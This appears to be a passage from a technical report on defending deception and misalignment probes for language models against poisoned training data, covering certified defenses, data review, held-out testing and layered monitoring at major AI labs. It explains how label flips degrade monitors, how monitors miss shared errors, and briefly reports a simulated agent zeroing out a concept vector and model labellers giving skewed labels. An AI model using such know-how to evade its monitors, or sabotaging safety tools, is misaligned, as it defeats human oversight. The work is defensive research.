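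| Median of means | Bad examples in fewer than half the blocks | Enough examples for many blocks | Good on word embeddings, little help on steering data |
| Spectral filtering | Groups that add unusual variance in one direction | About $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples and a known covariance | Failed badly on word embeddings |
| Quantum entropy scoring | Groups that add variance in several directions | Similar to filtering | Best on word embeddings, little help on steering data |
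| Lee–Valiant | Examples far from the centre | Billions in theory; 800 pairs often enough in practice | Near-clean steering in most tests, but sometimes harmful with similar behaviours |
| Bounded and trimmed losses | False labels that the probe hasn't fitted | A strong penalty or more examples than the probe can memorise | None known |
| Loss correction | Random label errors | Reliable estimates of the error rates | None known |
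| Sever | Groups with unusual gradients | Many more examples than dimensions | None known |
| Sparse-autoencoder denoising | Features that differ little between classes | A sparse autoencoder trained for the model | Mixed steering results, with no planted examples |

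## Guarantees against a fixed number of bad examples

The guarantees for robust estimators limit the error in a probe's weights, usually under assumptions that a small concept dataset doesn't meet. A certificate guarantees less but doesn't need those assumptions. It guarantees that a single prediction, such as "this reply is deceptive", will stay the same when the monitor is retrained, however someone changes up to $r$ training examples. The value of $r$ can differ between replies and can be zero. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that a classifier gets right and whose answers provably stay the same under $r$ alterations.

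The penalty-based limit on how far a probe's weights can move already gives a certificate for any score far enough from the threshold, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. Most methods that give better certificates change how the monitor computes its output.

### Random label flips

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certificates for individual predictions against data poisoning, though they cover only changed labels. Suppose a builder flips each training label at random with probability $q$, trains a classifier, and repeats this many times with new flips. The monitor gives the answer that most of these classifiers give. If an attacker has already changed a few labels, the random flips largely hide the difference.

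Suppose the winning answer gets a share $p$ of the votes. It can't change as long as the number of labels the attacker flips is at most

$$r = \frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, the guarantee covers up to four flips when $q = 0.3$ and none when $q = 0.1$. More noise hides the attacker's flips better, but it also makes the classifiers worse and the vote closer.

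Training thousands of classifiers for this would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a linear classifier that needs no repeated training. It fits labels of 0 and 1 by penalised least squares. If the rows of $X$ are the training activations, the score of a new activation $x$ is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i y_i, \qquad \alpha = X\,(X^\top X + \lambda \mathbf{1})^{-1} x .$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is the weight of label $i$ in this one prediction, and it doesn't depend on any label. The classifier predicts 1 if the sum is at least one half. When labels are flipped at random, the terms of the sum become independent random variables, and a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that the sum falls on the other side of one half. This gives a guaranteed minimum for $p$ without training any noisy classifiers.

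Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the defence on the same 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish as Koh and Liang. Without it, they could reverse the classifier's answer on more than 99% of test images by flipping at most 23 labels, chosen separately for each image. With the defence, 81.3% of test images were both correctly classified and certified against 23 flips. The noise was only $q = 0.0001$, so the formula requires the losing answer's share of the vote to be below about $10^{-184}$. Sampling can't establish a share that small, so the analytical bound is needed. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, half the test images were certified against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels.

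The method suits probes because it uses a linear classifier on fixed features, and a language model's activations are fixed before anyone labels the concept dataset. But Rosenfeld and colleagues assume fewer features than training examples, and in several tests they used only 30 to 128 features per image. Someone with 300 examples and 3,584 activation entries per example would have to compress the activations first. Compression that ignores the labels is safe from label flips, but altered texts could still distort it.

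### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method whose guarantee also covers altered, added and deleted examples. The builder divides the training data into separate groups, trains one classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote.

For example, a builder might split 200 examples into 20 fixed groups of ten and train one probe on each group. An altered example affects only the probe trained on its group, so it can switch at most one vote. If 17 probes classify a new reply as deceptive and three classify it as honest, six altered examples can reduce the majority to 11 to 9, and the monitor still flags the reply. A seventh can at most force a tie, and the monitor still flags the reply if the builder decided in advance to count ties as deceptive.

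The guarantee depends on how the builder assigns examples to groups. Levine and Feizi calculate each example's group from its content, so adding or deleting one example never moves another. But altering an example may move it to a different group, which can switch two votes. The same 17 to 3 vote would then be safe against only three altered examples.

The probes must also share nothing that depends on the concept dataset. If the builder uses all 200 examples to choose a layer or a penalty, one bad example can influence all 20 probes. The builder can set each probe's threshold on the same harmless traffic, as long as nobody has tampered with it.

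The drawback is that each probe learns from only ten examples. According to the curve Wu and Wei fitted for last-token probes on a 7-billion-parameter model, 200 labels take a probe 61% of the way from chance to its best possible performance, and ten labels take it only 20%. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the figures are 83% and 44%. The figures for ten labels are extrapolations, because Wu and Wei's smallest training sets had 32. Voting recovers some of the lost performance because the probes make different random errors.

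In Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results, the guarantee depends heavily on the features. In the first three rows of the table, each network learned only from its own group. In the last three, the classifiers shared features that another network had learned from all the images, without labels. The last column gives the number of changes to which at least half the test images are provably robust.

| Changes covered | Groups | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
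|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added or deleted images | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Added or deleted images | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Added or deleted images | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Flipped labels | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| Flipped labels | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| Flipped labels | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With good features, a classifier trained on 50 images could still be right three quarters of the time. The guarantee in those rows covers only altered labels, since altered images could have corrupted the shared features. Probes don't have this limitation, because the concept dataset isn't used to train the language model that supplies their features. Partition voting over probes could therefore cover altered texts as well as altered labels.

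### Whether to divide the data at all

Levine and Feizi assume that one flipped label is always enough to switch a classifier's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many flips each classifier can withstand. In one test on CIFAR-10 with a strong penalty, splitting the data into ten groups gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 groups. A single classifier trained on all the data often did better than any vote.

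One of their cases is close to a difference-of-means probe. They prove that under a strong enough penalty, a support vector machine gives every training example the same weight, whatever the labels. If the activations are measured from their overall mean and the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the linear version of this classifier answers according to the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so the worst attack flips the labels of the largest terms that support the current answer. Computing the exact certificate only requires sorting those terms.

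The certificate is small in the earlier example with 100 clean pairs, 3,584 activation entries and noise of 0.2. For a typical deceptive reply, the 200 terms average 0.25 and sum to about 50, but their standard deviation is about 2.4. Flipping the five largest terms reverses the sign of the sum, so the certificate is four flips. If the builder instead divides the same data into 20 groups and trains a probe on each, each probe is right only about 62% of the time, and a typical vote is 12 to 8 or 13 to 7. Such a vote is guaranteed to survive only one or two altered examples, although the guarantee then also covers changed texts.

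Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, seek a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing how the victim fits the classifier. Their measure is the smallest number of label flips that would let some linear classifier fit all the labels and give the attacker's chosen answer. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so no fast method is likely to work in general, and they compute lower and upper bounds instead.

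Their tests include posts from a white supremacist forum, labelled for hate speech and represented by features from BERT, an early language model. With 9,632 training posts, the upper limit averaged 891 flips, but the guaranteed minimum averaged 0.1. The average minimum was below one flip on 11 of their 15 datasets. On most concept datasets the true number would be zero, because a linear probe with more dimensions than examples can usually fit any set of labels. A useful certificate for a probe must therefore account for the fitting method.

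### Later certificates for small datasets and mixed attacks

Two papers from 2022 develop partition voting further. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* improves the certificates by giving each example to several classifiers in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. A constant factor can still matter a great deal when there are 200 examples.

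Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random subsets of the training data with random noise in the inputs and labels. Their certificates can also cover changes to the input being classified, such as an attacker's trigger. They tested the method only on images. Adding label noise beat random subsets alone only on tasks with two classes, but most safety probes are of this kind. They trained 10,000 classifiers for the handwritten digits. Training that many neural networks takes a lot of compute, but 10,000 linear probes would take less than two minutes at a hundredth of a second per fit.

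*FCert* (2024) provides certificates for classifiers with only a few training examples per class. It uses frozen features from large pretrained models and includes tests on text. For each class, it measures the distances from a new case to the training examples, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average.

Suppose a class has ten examples and the method discards the three largest and three smallest distances. If someone alters three examples, the average of the remaining four distances can't rise above the average of the four largest original distances or fall below that of the four smallest. The answer is certified if no other class could win, however the altered examples were divided between the classes. The method resembles a robust mean, but which distances it discards depends on the new case, so the guarantee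 is for that case.

Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, also compare each input with a written description of each class. An attacker who can alter only the training examples can't change these descriptions. On one image benchmark, certified accuracy with three altered examples was 92%, compared with 70% for *FCert*, but these percentages come from only ten rounds of testing with one test image per class per round. Written descriptions might help a monitor detect deception, but a short description of lying could introduce its own bias.

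### Bounds on the damage after filtering

A builder may prefer to delete suspicious examples and train one classifier on the rest. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates an upper bound on the harm the remaining bad examples could do. The bound applies to the average loss over many cases, so it doesn't guarantee any single answer.

Suppose an attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ bad examples to $n$ clean ones, and the filter lets through only examples in an allowed region $F$. For any weight vector $w$, define

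$$U(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} \ell(w; x_i, y_i) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(w; x, y).$$

The first term is the average loss of $w$ on the clean data, and the second is the most that the bad examples could add. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss, so the trained classifier's total, divided by $n$, can't exceed $U(w)$ for any $w$. Its loss on the clean examples is part of that total, so every $U(w)$ is an upper limit on that loss too. An algorithm searches for the lowest such limit.

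The bound applies to new cases only if the loss on them is close to the loss on the clean training data and the filter does not remove clean examples that matter. The first condition is doubtful for a weakly penalised probe that fits 300 examples perfectly. Calculating the bound also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare filters in advance rather than to guarantee a deployed system.

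They tested a filter that knew the true class centres and removed examples too far from them. Even with 30 bad examples added for every 100 clean ones, the certified error was at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. On film reviews, adding just 3% bad data raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same kind of filter. They attribute this to the many irrelevant features in text, which give an attacker more freedom in choosing bad examples. In practice, a builder also has to estimate the class centres from data that may already be corrupted. When the filter used estimated centres, 30% added data raised the error on the digits to 40%, although the classifier remained safe with up to 5%.

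*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later showed that adding 3% poisoned data could get past five common kinds of automatic outlier filter. The added data raised the error from 3% to 24% on spam emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

### What the guarantees leave out

A certificate guarantees that two datasets give the same answer if they differ in at most $r$ examples. The guarantee holds whichever of the two produced the vote, so if a dataset with six bad examples gives a 17 to 3 vote, the corrected dataset would have given the same answer. Accidental errors also count towards the six. At the 0.74% error rate that Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated for their transcripts, 200 examples would contain one or two wrong labels, leaving room for at least four planted ones.

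With 20 probes, even a unanimous vote can't be certified against more than ten altered examples. If a third of the 100 positives were wrong, a rate similar to the share of doubtful lies in one part of Liars' Bench, there would be about 33 errors, far more than the certificate covers. The certificate would still limit the further harm an attacker could do, but only compared with a monitor already trained on the bad labels.

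An answer can also be stable but wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is infinitely robust. Devbunova's first probe for evaluation awareness had learned to recognise the layout of a prompt. If a builder split its training data into 20 groups and trained a probe on each, every group would contain the same misleading pattern. The probes would probably all make the same mistake on a conversational test prompt, and the wrong answer would get the largest possible certificate.

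A deployed monitor can calculate a certificate for every new reply, because counting votes doesn't require the true label. But high certified accuracy on test data may not carry over to unfamiliar replies. If the probes disagree more about these, their certificates will shrink, which at least warns the builder, but the builder can't tell from the votes when the probes agree on a wrong answer.

No certificate for a language-model safety probe appears to have been published. The hate-speech classifiers that Gupta and colleagues tested are the closest in subject, and the text experiments in *FCert* are the closest in method. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to the text a language model writes, to try to rule out specific harmful outputs, but it doesn't cover monitors that read activations. Training 20 probes instead of one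 would take almost no extra compute, and it would let a builder report what share of the monitor's correct detections would survive one, three or six altered training examples, alongside the usual detection rate at 1% false alarms.

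## Checking the data and limiting the damage

A certificate limits the effect of bad examples without finding them. A builder can also read the dataset and remove bad examples. How well this protects a probe depends on how many replies the builder reads and whether the bad ones are recognizable.

### Reading a sample

Suppose 10 of 200 examples are bad and a reviewer reads 40 chosen at random. The first bad example falls outside the sample with probability 160/200, the second then does so with probability 159/199, and so on. The chance of missing all ten is

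$$\frac{160}{200}\cdot\frac{159}{199}\cdots\frac{151}{191} \approx 0.10,$$

so the sample contains at least one bad example about 90% of the time. The reviewer still has to recognise it. The table shows how the chance of spotting at least one depends on this.

| Chance of recognising a bad example | Reviewer reads 40 | Reviewer reads all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 66% | 99.9% |
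| 10% | 18% | 65% |

A random sample of 40 contains only two of the ten bad examples on average, so a reviewer who finds one should read the other 160 as well. Finding none doesn't guarantee that the other 160 are clean. Even if 12 of the 200 were bad, a random sample of 40 would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

Rarer errors need larger samples. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 3 bad examples in a dataset of 300, the reviewer has to read 189, and might as well read all 300. Knowing where errors are likely helps. If the ten bad examples are all among 100 positives, reading 40 positives instead of 40 examples from both classes raises the chance of including at least one from 90% to 99.6%.

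### Faults that no single reply shows

Someone who reads the replies one by one can't tell that a kind of lie is missing, or see a pattern such as the links in the shop's dataset, because no single reply is wrong.

The builder can reveal the links by comparing length, format, source and common words between the two classes, or by training a classifier on word counts alone, as Wu and Wei did. To find a missing kind of example, the builder first needs a list of the kinds the dataset should contain. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) took a list of 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 book, including white lies, exaggeration, evasion, concealment and partial truths. They used the list to write training instructions, but it would also work as a checklist.

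A reader also can't tell from a false answer whether the model believed it. MASK, a benchmark for lying under pressure, therefore includes a separate prompt for each case to find out what the model believes. Builders could run the same check on their positive examples.

In datasets that follow Apollo's instructed-honesty recipe, the two instructions can cause problems even when all 200 facts are unremarkable. Natarajan and colleagues describe a test scenario about Boeing that set truthfulness against loyalty. The probe trained with the standard instructions flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while one trained with instructions about overt lies correctly scored it as honest. The researchers suspect that the standard probe flags truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

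It therefore also makes sense to read the texts that the finished probe responds to. Goodfire looked for the internet texts that most strongly activated its reward-hacking direction. One was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information it would need later. The direction came from synthetic code examples, so these texts suggest that it represents more than a coding style. Reading the lowest-scoring texts could also help, since many of those for the shop's probe would contain links.

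### Choosing what to read first

When there are too many examples to read, reviewers can rank them by influence and read the most suspicious ones first. If half of the ten bad examples rank in the top 40, a reviewer who reads those 40 sees five of them, compared with the two expected in a random sample of 40.

These rankings can miss groups of similar bad examples, so a sensible compromise is to read 20 high-ranking examples and 20 random ones. Unlike the high-ranking ones, the random examples also give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate.

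Disagreements between labellers can also help find wrong labels. Suppose two people separately label the same 200 replies and each gets 5% wrong at random. The first person makes about ten errors, and the second repeats only about one in twenty of them. They disagree on about 19 replies, which include on average 9.5 of the first person's ten errors. A third person can check those 19 in a few minutes.

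This fails if both labellers misunderstand the concept in the same way. In the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 gave many wrong labels when the truth would discourage refusals. Both would be wrong in at least 60% of pairs, however their answers were paired. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost always right, so it would have disagreed with nearly all of their wrong labels. Two labellers from different developers are therefore a better check than two from the same one. The builder should also not tell them what the labels are for, since the Claude judges made fewer errors when they weren't told.

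### Testing on data from another source

A test set can reveal unnoticed damage in the training data, provided it doesn't contain the same mistakes. Tests on data from the same source often make a probe look better than it is. For each of ten deception datasets, Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. Nine of the ten probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993. On the same ten datasets, the standard instructed-honesty probe, which was trained on unrelated facts, scored between 0.374 and 0.984.

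*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the researchers deliberately made every test set different in kind from the training data. Only the tests included long texts, known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and automatically generated attacks. The tests showed that earlier types of probe, when trained on short texts, did poorly on long ones.

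A small independent test set can detect large damage. In the two-dimensional example, replacing 20 of 100 positives lowered the detection rate at 1% false alarms from 84% to 63%. To detect a drop this large, 26 clean positives are enough if the builder decides in advance to investigate when the probe misses eight or more of them. An undamaged probe would miss that many less than 5% of the time, while the damaged one would do so 80% of the time.

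Detecting smaller losses takes far more data. When ten replacements lower the rate only from 84% to 80%, the same standard requires about 550 clean positives. If the probe misses every case of a kind that makes up 2% of all positives, the builder needs about 3,000. A random set of 25 has only a 40% chance of containing even one such case.

A test aimed at a specific fault needs far fewer examples, but someone has to suspect the fault first. The shop's probe catches 22% of deceptive replies that contain a link, when it should catch 84%. If the builder suspects links, they can write five such replies and investigate if the probe misses three or more. A sound probe would fail this test 3% of the time, and the faulty one 93%.

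Builders also need to keep the test data out of their design choices. Natarajan and colleagues set aside 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses from each of three datasets to choose the probe with the best average performance, and never used them for the final evaluation. For their other comparison, they ran every candidate on each dataset and reported the best probe for one kind of deception. The average AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.797, but part of this gain may come from choosing the probe after seeing the results, so a builder who had to choose in advance would probably gain less.

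### Keeping records and separating jobs

A reviewer who finds a bad example needs to know where it came from. A useful record lists the person or model that wrote the text, the prompt used, the person or model that chose the label, and the date of each later change. The builder can then check everything else from that source.

To detect later tampering, the builder can store a cryptographic hash of the approved dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A second person can check the finished weights by refitting the probe in seconds and comparing the results, because a difference of means and a penalised logistic regression each have only one correct answer for a given dataset and settings. This comparison would catch an agent that replaced a concept vector with zeros, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in one of Anthropic's simulations. These checks only work if the agent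 can't edit the hash, the records and the second copy too.

Records don't show whether a label is right. Wrong labels are easier to catch if one person or model writes the texts and another labels them. When one model does both jobs, any misunderstanding it has of lying affects both the text and the label, so no disagreement reveals the mistake. With the jobs separated, a writer can still leave out certain kinds of lies, and a labeller can still flip labels. But an attacker who wants to give a false label to a text chosen for its effect needs access to both jobs, or a labeller whom the writer can fool.

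Apollo's instructed-honesty recipe makes this separation impossible, because the instruction before each statement is also its label. The best substitute is to have someone else write a second pair of instructions, train a second probe with them, and compare the two probes.

### Comparing probes from different datasets

Suppose two teams build datasets for the same concept without sharing texts, instructions or judges. Someone who corrupts one dataset leaves the other intact, so probes trained on the two datasets should start to disagree. It is better to compare the probes' scores on the same texts than their weights, which can differ widely even when both datasets are clean. In the earlier example with 3,584 activation entries and 100 clean pairs, chance variation alone tilts each probe's weight vector by about 59° from the true direction, so the cosine between two sound probes' vectors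 would be only about 0.26.

Natarajan and colleagues trained probes with instructions for their 16 kinds of deception and for seven harmless behaviours, such as joking, then calculated the correlation between the scores of each pair of probes. The probes fell into five groups.

| Probes in the group | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| White lies, exaggeration, evasion, tricks, forgery, false alarms | 0.84 to 0.97 |
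| Overt lies, concealment, bluffing, partial truths, impersonation, dishonesty under pressure | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| Hoaxes, pretence, backstabbing | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| Counterfeiting | (one probe) |
| Harmless behaviours | 0.47 to 0.84 |

Probes for different kinds of deception can therefore disagree quite a lot without any corruption. A correlation of 0.52 is worth investigating, but it isn't evidence of poisoning. The high correlations may also overstate how well independent probes would agree. All of these probes learned from the same facts, on the same layer of the same model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the instructions.

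High correlation doesn't rule out serious damage either. In the two-dimensional example with 20 replaced positives, the corrupted probe's scores would have a correlation of 0.93 with the clean probe's on a test set with equal numbers of each class. Yet the corrupted probe catches 63% of deceptive cases and the clean one 84%. Setting both thresholds for 1% false alarms and reading the cases that only one probe flags is more informative than the correlation. In this example, those cases would include at least 21% of the deceptive ones.

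Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining several specialised probes in one monitor. If any probe can trigger an alarm, the others may catch what a corrupted one misses, but false alarms add up. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1% with five probes, the builder may have to limit each to 0.2%. In the two-dimensional example, this stricter limit lowers a clean probe's detection rate from 84% to 68%. The combination does better than one probe only if the five catch different cases often enough to make up for that loss.

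### Probes in deployed systems

Large AI companies use probes alongside other monitors, so a corrupted probe may do more or less harm than its own detection rate suggests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that monitors the company's internal traffic for misalignment and unauthorised behaviour by agents. Activation probes form Layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists monitoring as one of several protections, along with alignment, sandboxing and blocking safeguards.

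Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published more detail about their probes, but these look for misuse by people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange, and a second stage checks the suspicious ones by combining a probe's score with that of a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

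Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score for Gemini. The system treats a request as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. A language model decides only the cases in between, about 8% in one test. Their best probes are more complex than a linear probe, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini.

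| Company | What the system looks for | Role of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misalignment and unauthorised behaviour by agents | First layer, before three automated layers and human response |
| Anthropic | Misuse involving weapons of mass destruction | Checks all exchanges, and contributes to the second stage |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse for cyberattacks | Decides the clear cases and passes on the uncertain ones |

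The misuse results are only partly relevant to misalignment. A reader can usually see whether a text asks for help with a weapon, and people who try to break the system supply new positive examples. Deception is harder to label, and real examples are rare. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* also notes that neither misuse system addresses the risk that reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade the probe.

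### How position changes the damage

Companies run probes first because this saves a lot of computation. An earlier version of Anthropic's system used a small language model to screen all exchanges and passed about 10% of them to a model three times as large. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the small model accounted for about 77% of the total computation. The final system, which includes probes, used an eighth as much computation as the earlier version. In one of the tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

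The drawback is that later monitors, however good, can't catch what the first one fails to flag, because they never receive it. Suppose a second monitor catches 90% of the deceptive cases that the probe flags. With the clean probe, the two together catch $0.84 \times 0.9$, or 76% of all deceptive cases. With the corrupted one, they catch $0.63 \times 0.9$, or 57%.

If both monitors instead check everything and either can raise an alarm, a case escapes only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, they together catch 98% of cases with the clean probe ($1 - 0.16 \times 0.1$) and 96% with the corrupted one ($1 - 0.37 \times 0.1$). The share of missed cases still more than doubles, from 1.6% to 3.7%. This setup also produces more false alarms, because each monitor adds its own.

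Lowering the probe's threshold is an easier improvement. Because a second monitor checks whatever the probe flags, the probe can flag far more than 1% of harmless cases. If it flags 10% of them, the clean probe in the two-dimensional example catches 98% of positives and the corrupted one 92%. After the second monitor, total detection is 88% with the clean probe and 83% with the corrupted one.

| Arrangement | Clean probe | Corrupted probe |
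|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, 1% false alarms | 84% | 63% |
| Second monitor checks what the probe flags, 1% of harmless cases | 76% | 57% |
| Second monitor checks what the probe flags, 10% of harmless cases | 88% | 83% |
| Both check everything, with independent errors | 98% | 96% |

A lower threshold also helps with the shop's misleading link. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe sends the second monitor 22% of the deceptive replies that contain a link. At 10%, it sends about 80%, but the second monitor then has to read ten times as many harmless replies.

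Google DeepMind's design has an extra risk because the probe's decision is final at both ends of the scale. Bad training data could push the scores of some harmless requests above the upper threshold, and the language model would not review them to correct the error.

### When two monitors miss the same cases

The figures of 98% and 96% assume that the two monitors make independent errors, which is doubtful if they learned from the same data. Suppose bad examples cause the probe to miss an extra 21% of deceptive cases, and a second monitor trained on those examples misses the same 21%. The second monitor also misses a tenth of the 16% that the clean probe would have missed anyway. Together they miss 22.6% of deceptive cases and catch 77%, compared with 96% if their errors were independent.

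Some evidence suggests that probes and other monitors make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with a separate classifier could be more robust than either alone. Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking missed by language models that read the monitored model's written reasoning. These results show that a monitor that reads activations and one that reads text can complement each other when the training data is sound, but not what would happen if both were trained on the same bad labels.

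A language model that follows written instructions, like the one in Google DeepMind's system, is safer in this respect because it doesn't learn from the concept dataset. But if the same model labelled the probe's training data, the probe may have learned to miss the same cases the model misses. A builder who uses one model to label the data should therefore use a different one as the second monitor.

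Builders can also check whether the two monitors miss the same cases. Suppose a clean probe misses 16% of clean positives and the second monitor misses 10%. If their errors were independent, both would miss about three of the same 200 clean positives. If both miss the same ten, they probably share a weakness. The builder should read those ten cases, since they may all be of one kind.

Once the system is running, the second monitor can check a random share of the traffic the probe did not flag. Suppose there are 1,000 deceptive cases a month, of which the clean probe misses 160 and the corrupted probe misses 370. If the second monitor checks a random 5% of unflagged traffic and catches 90% of the deceptive cases there, it finds about 7 with the clean probe and about 17 with the corrupted one. A builder who tracks this number each month could notice the damage without knowing which training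 examples were bad, as long as the second monitor can recognise the cases the probe misses.
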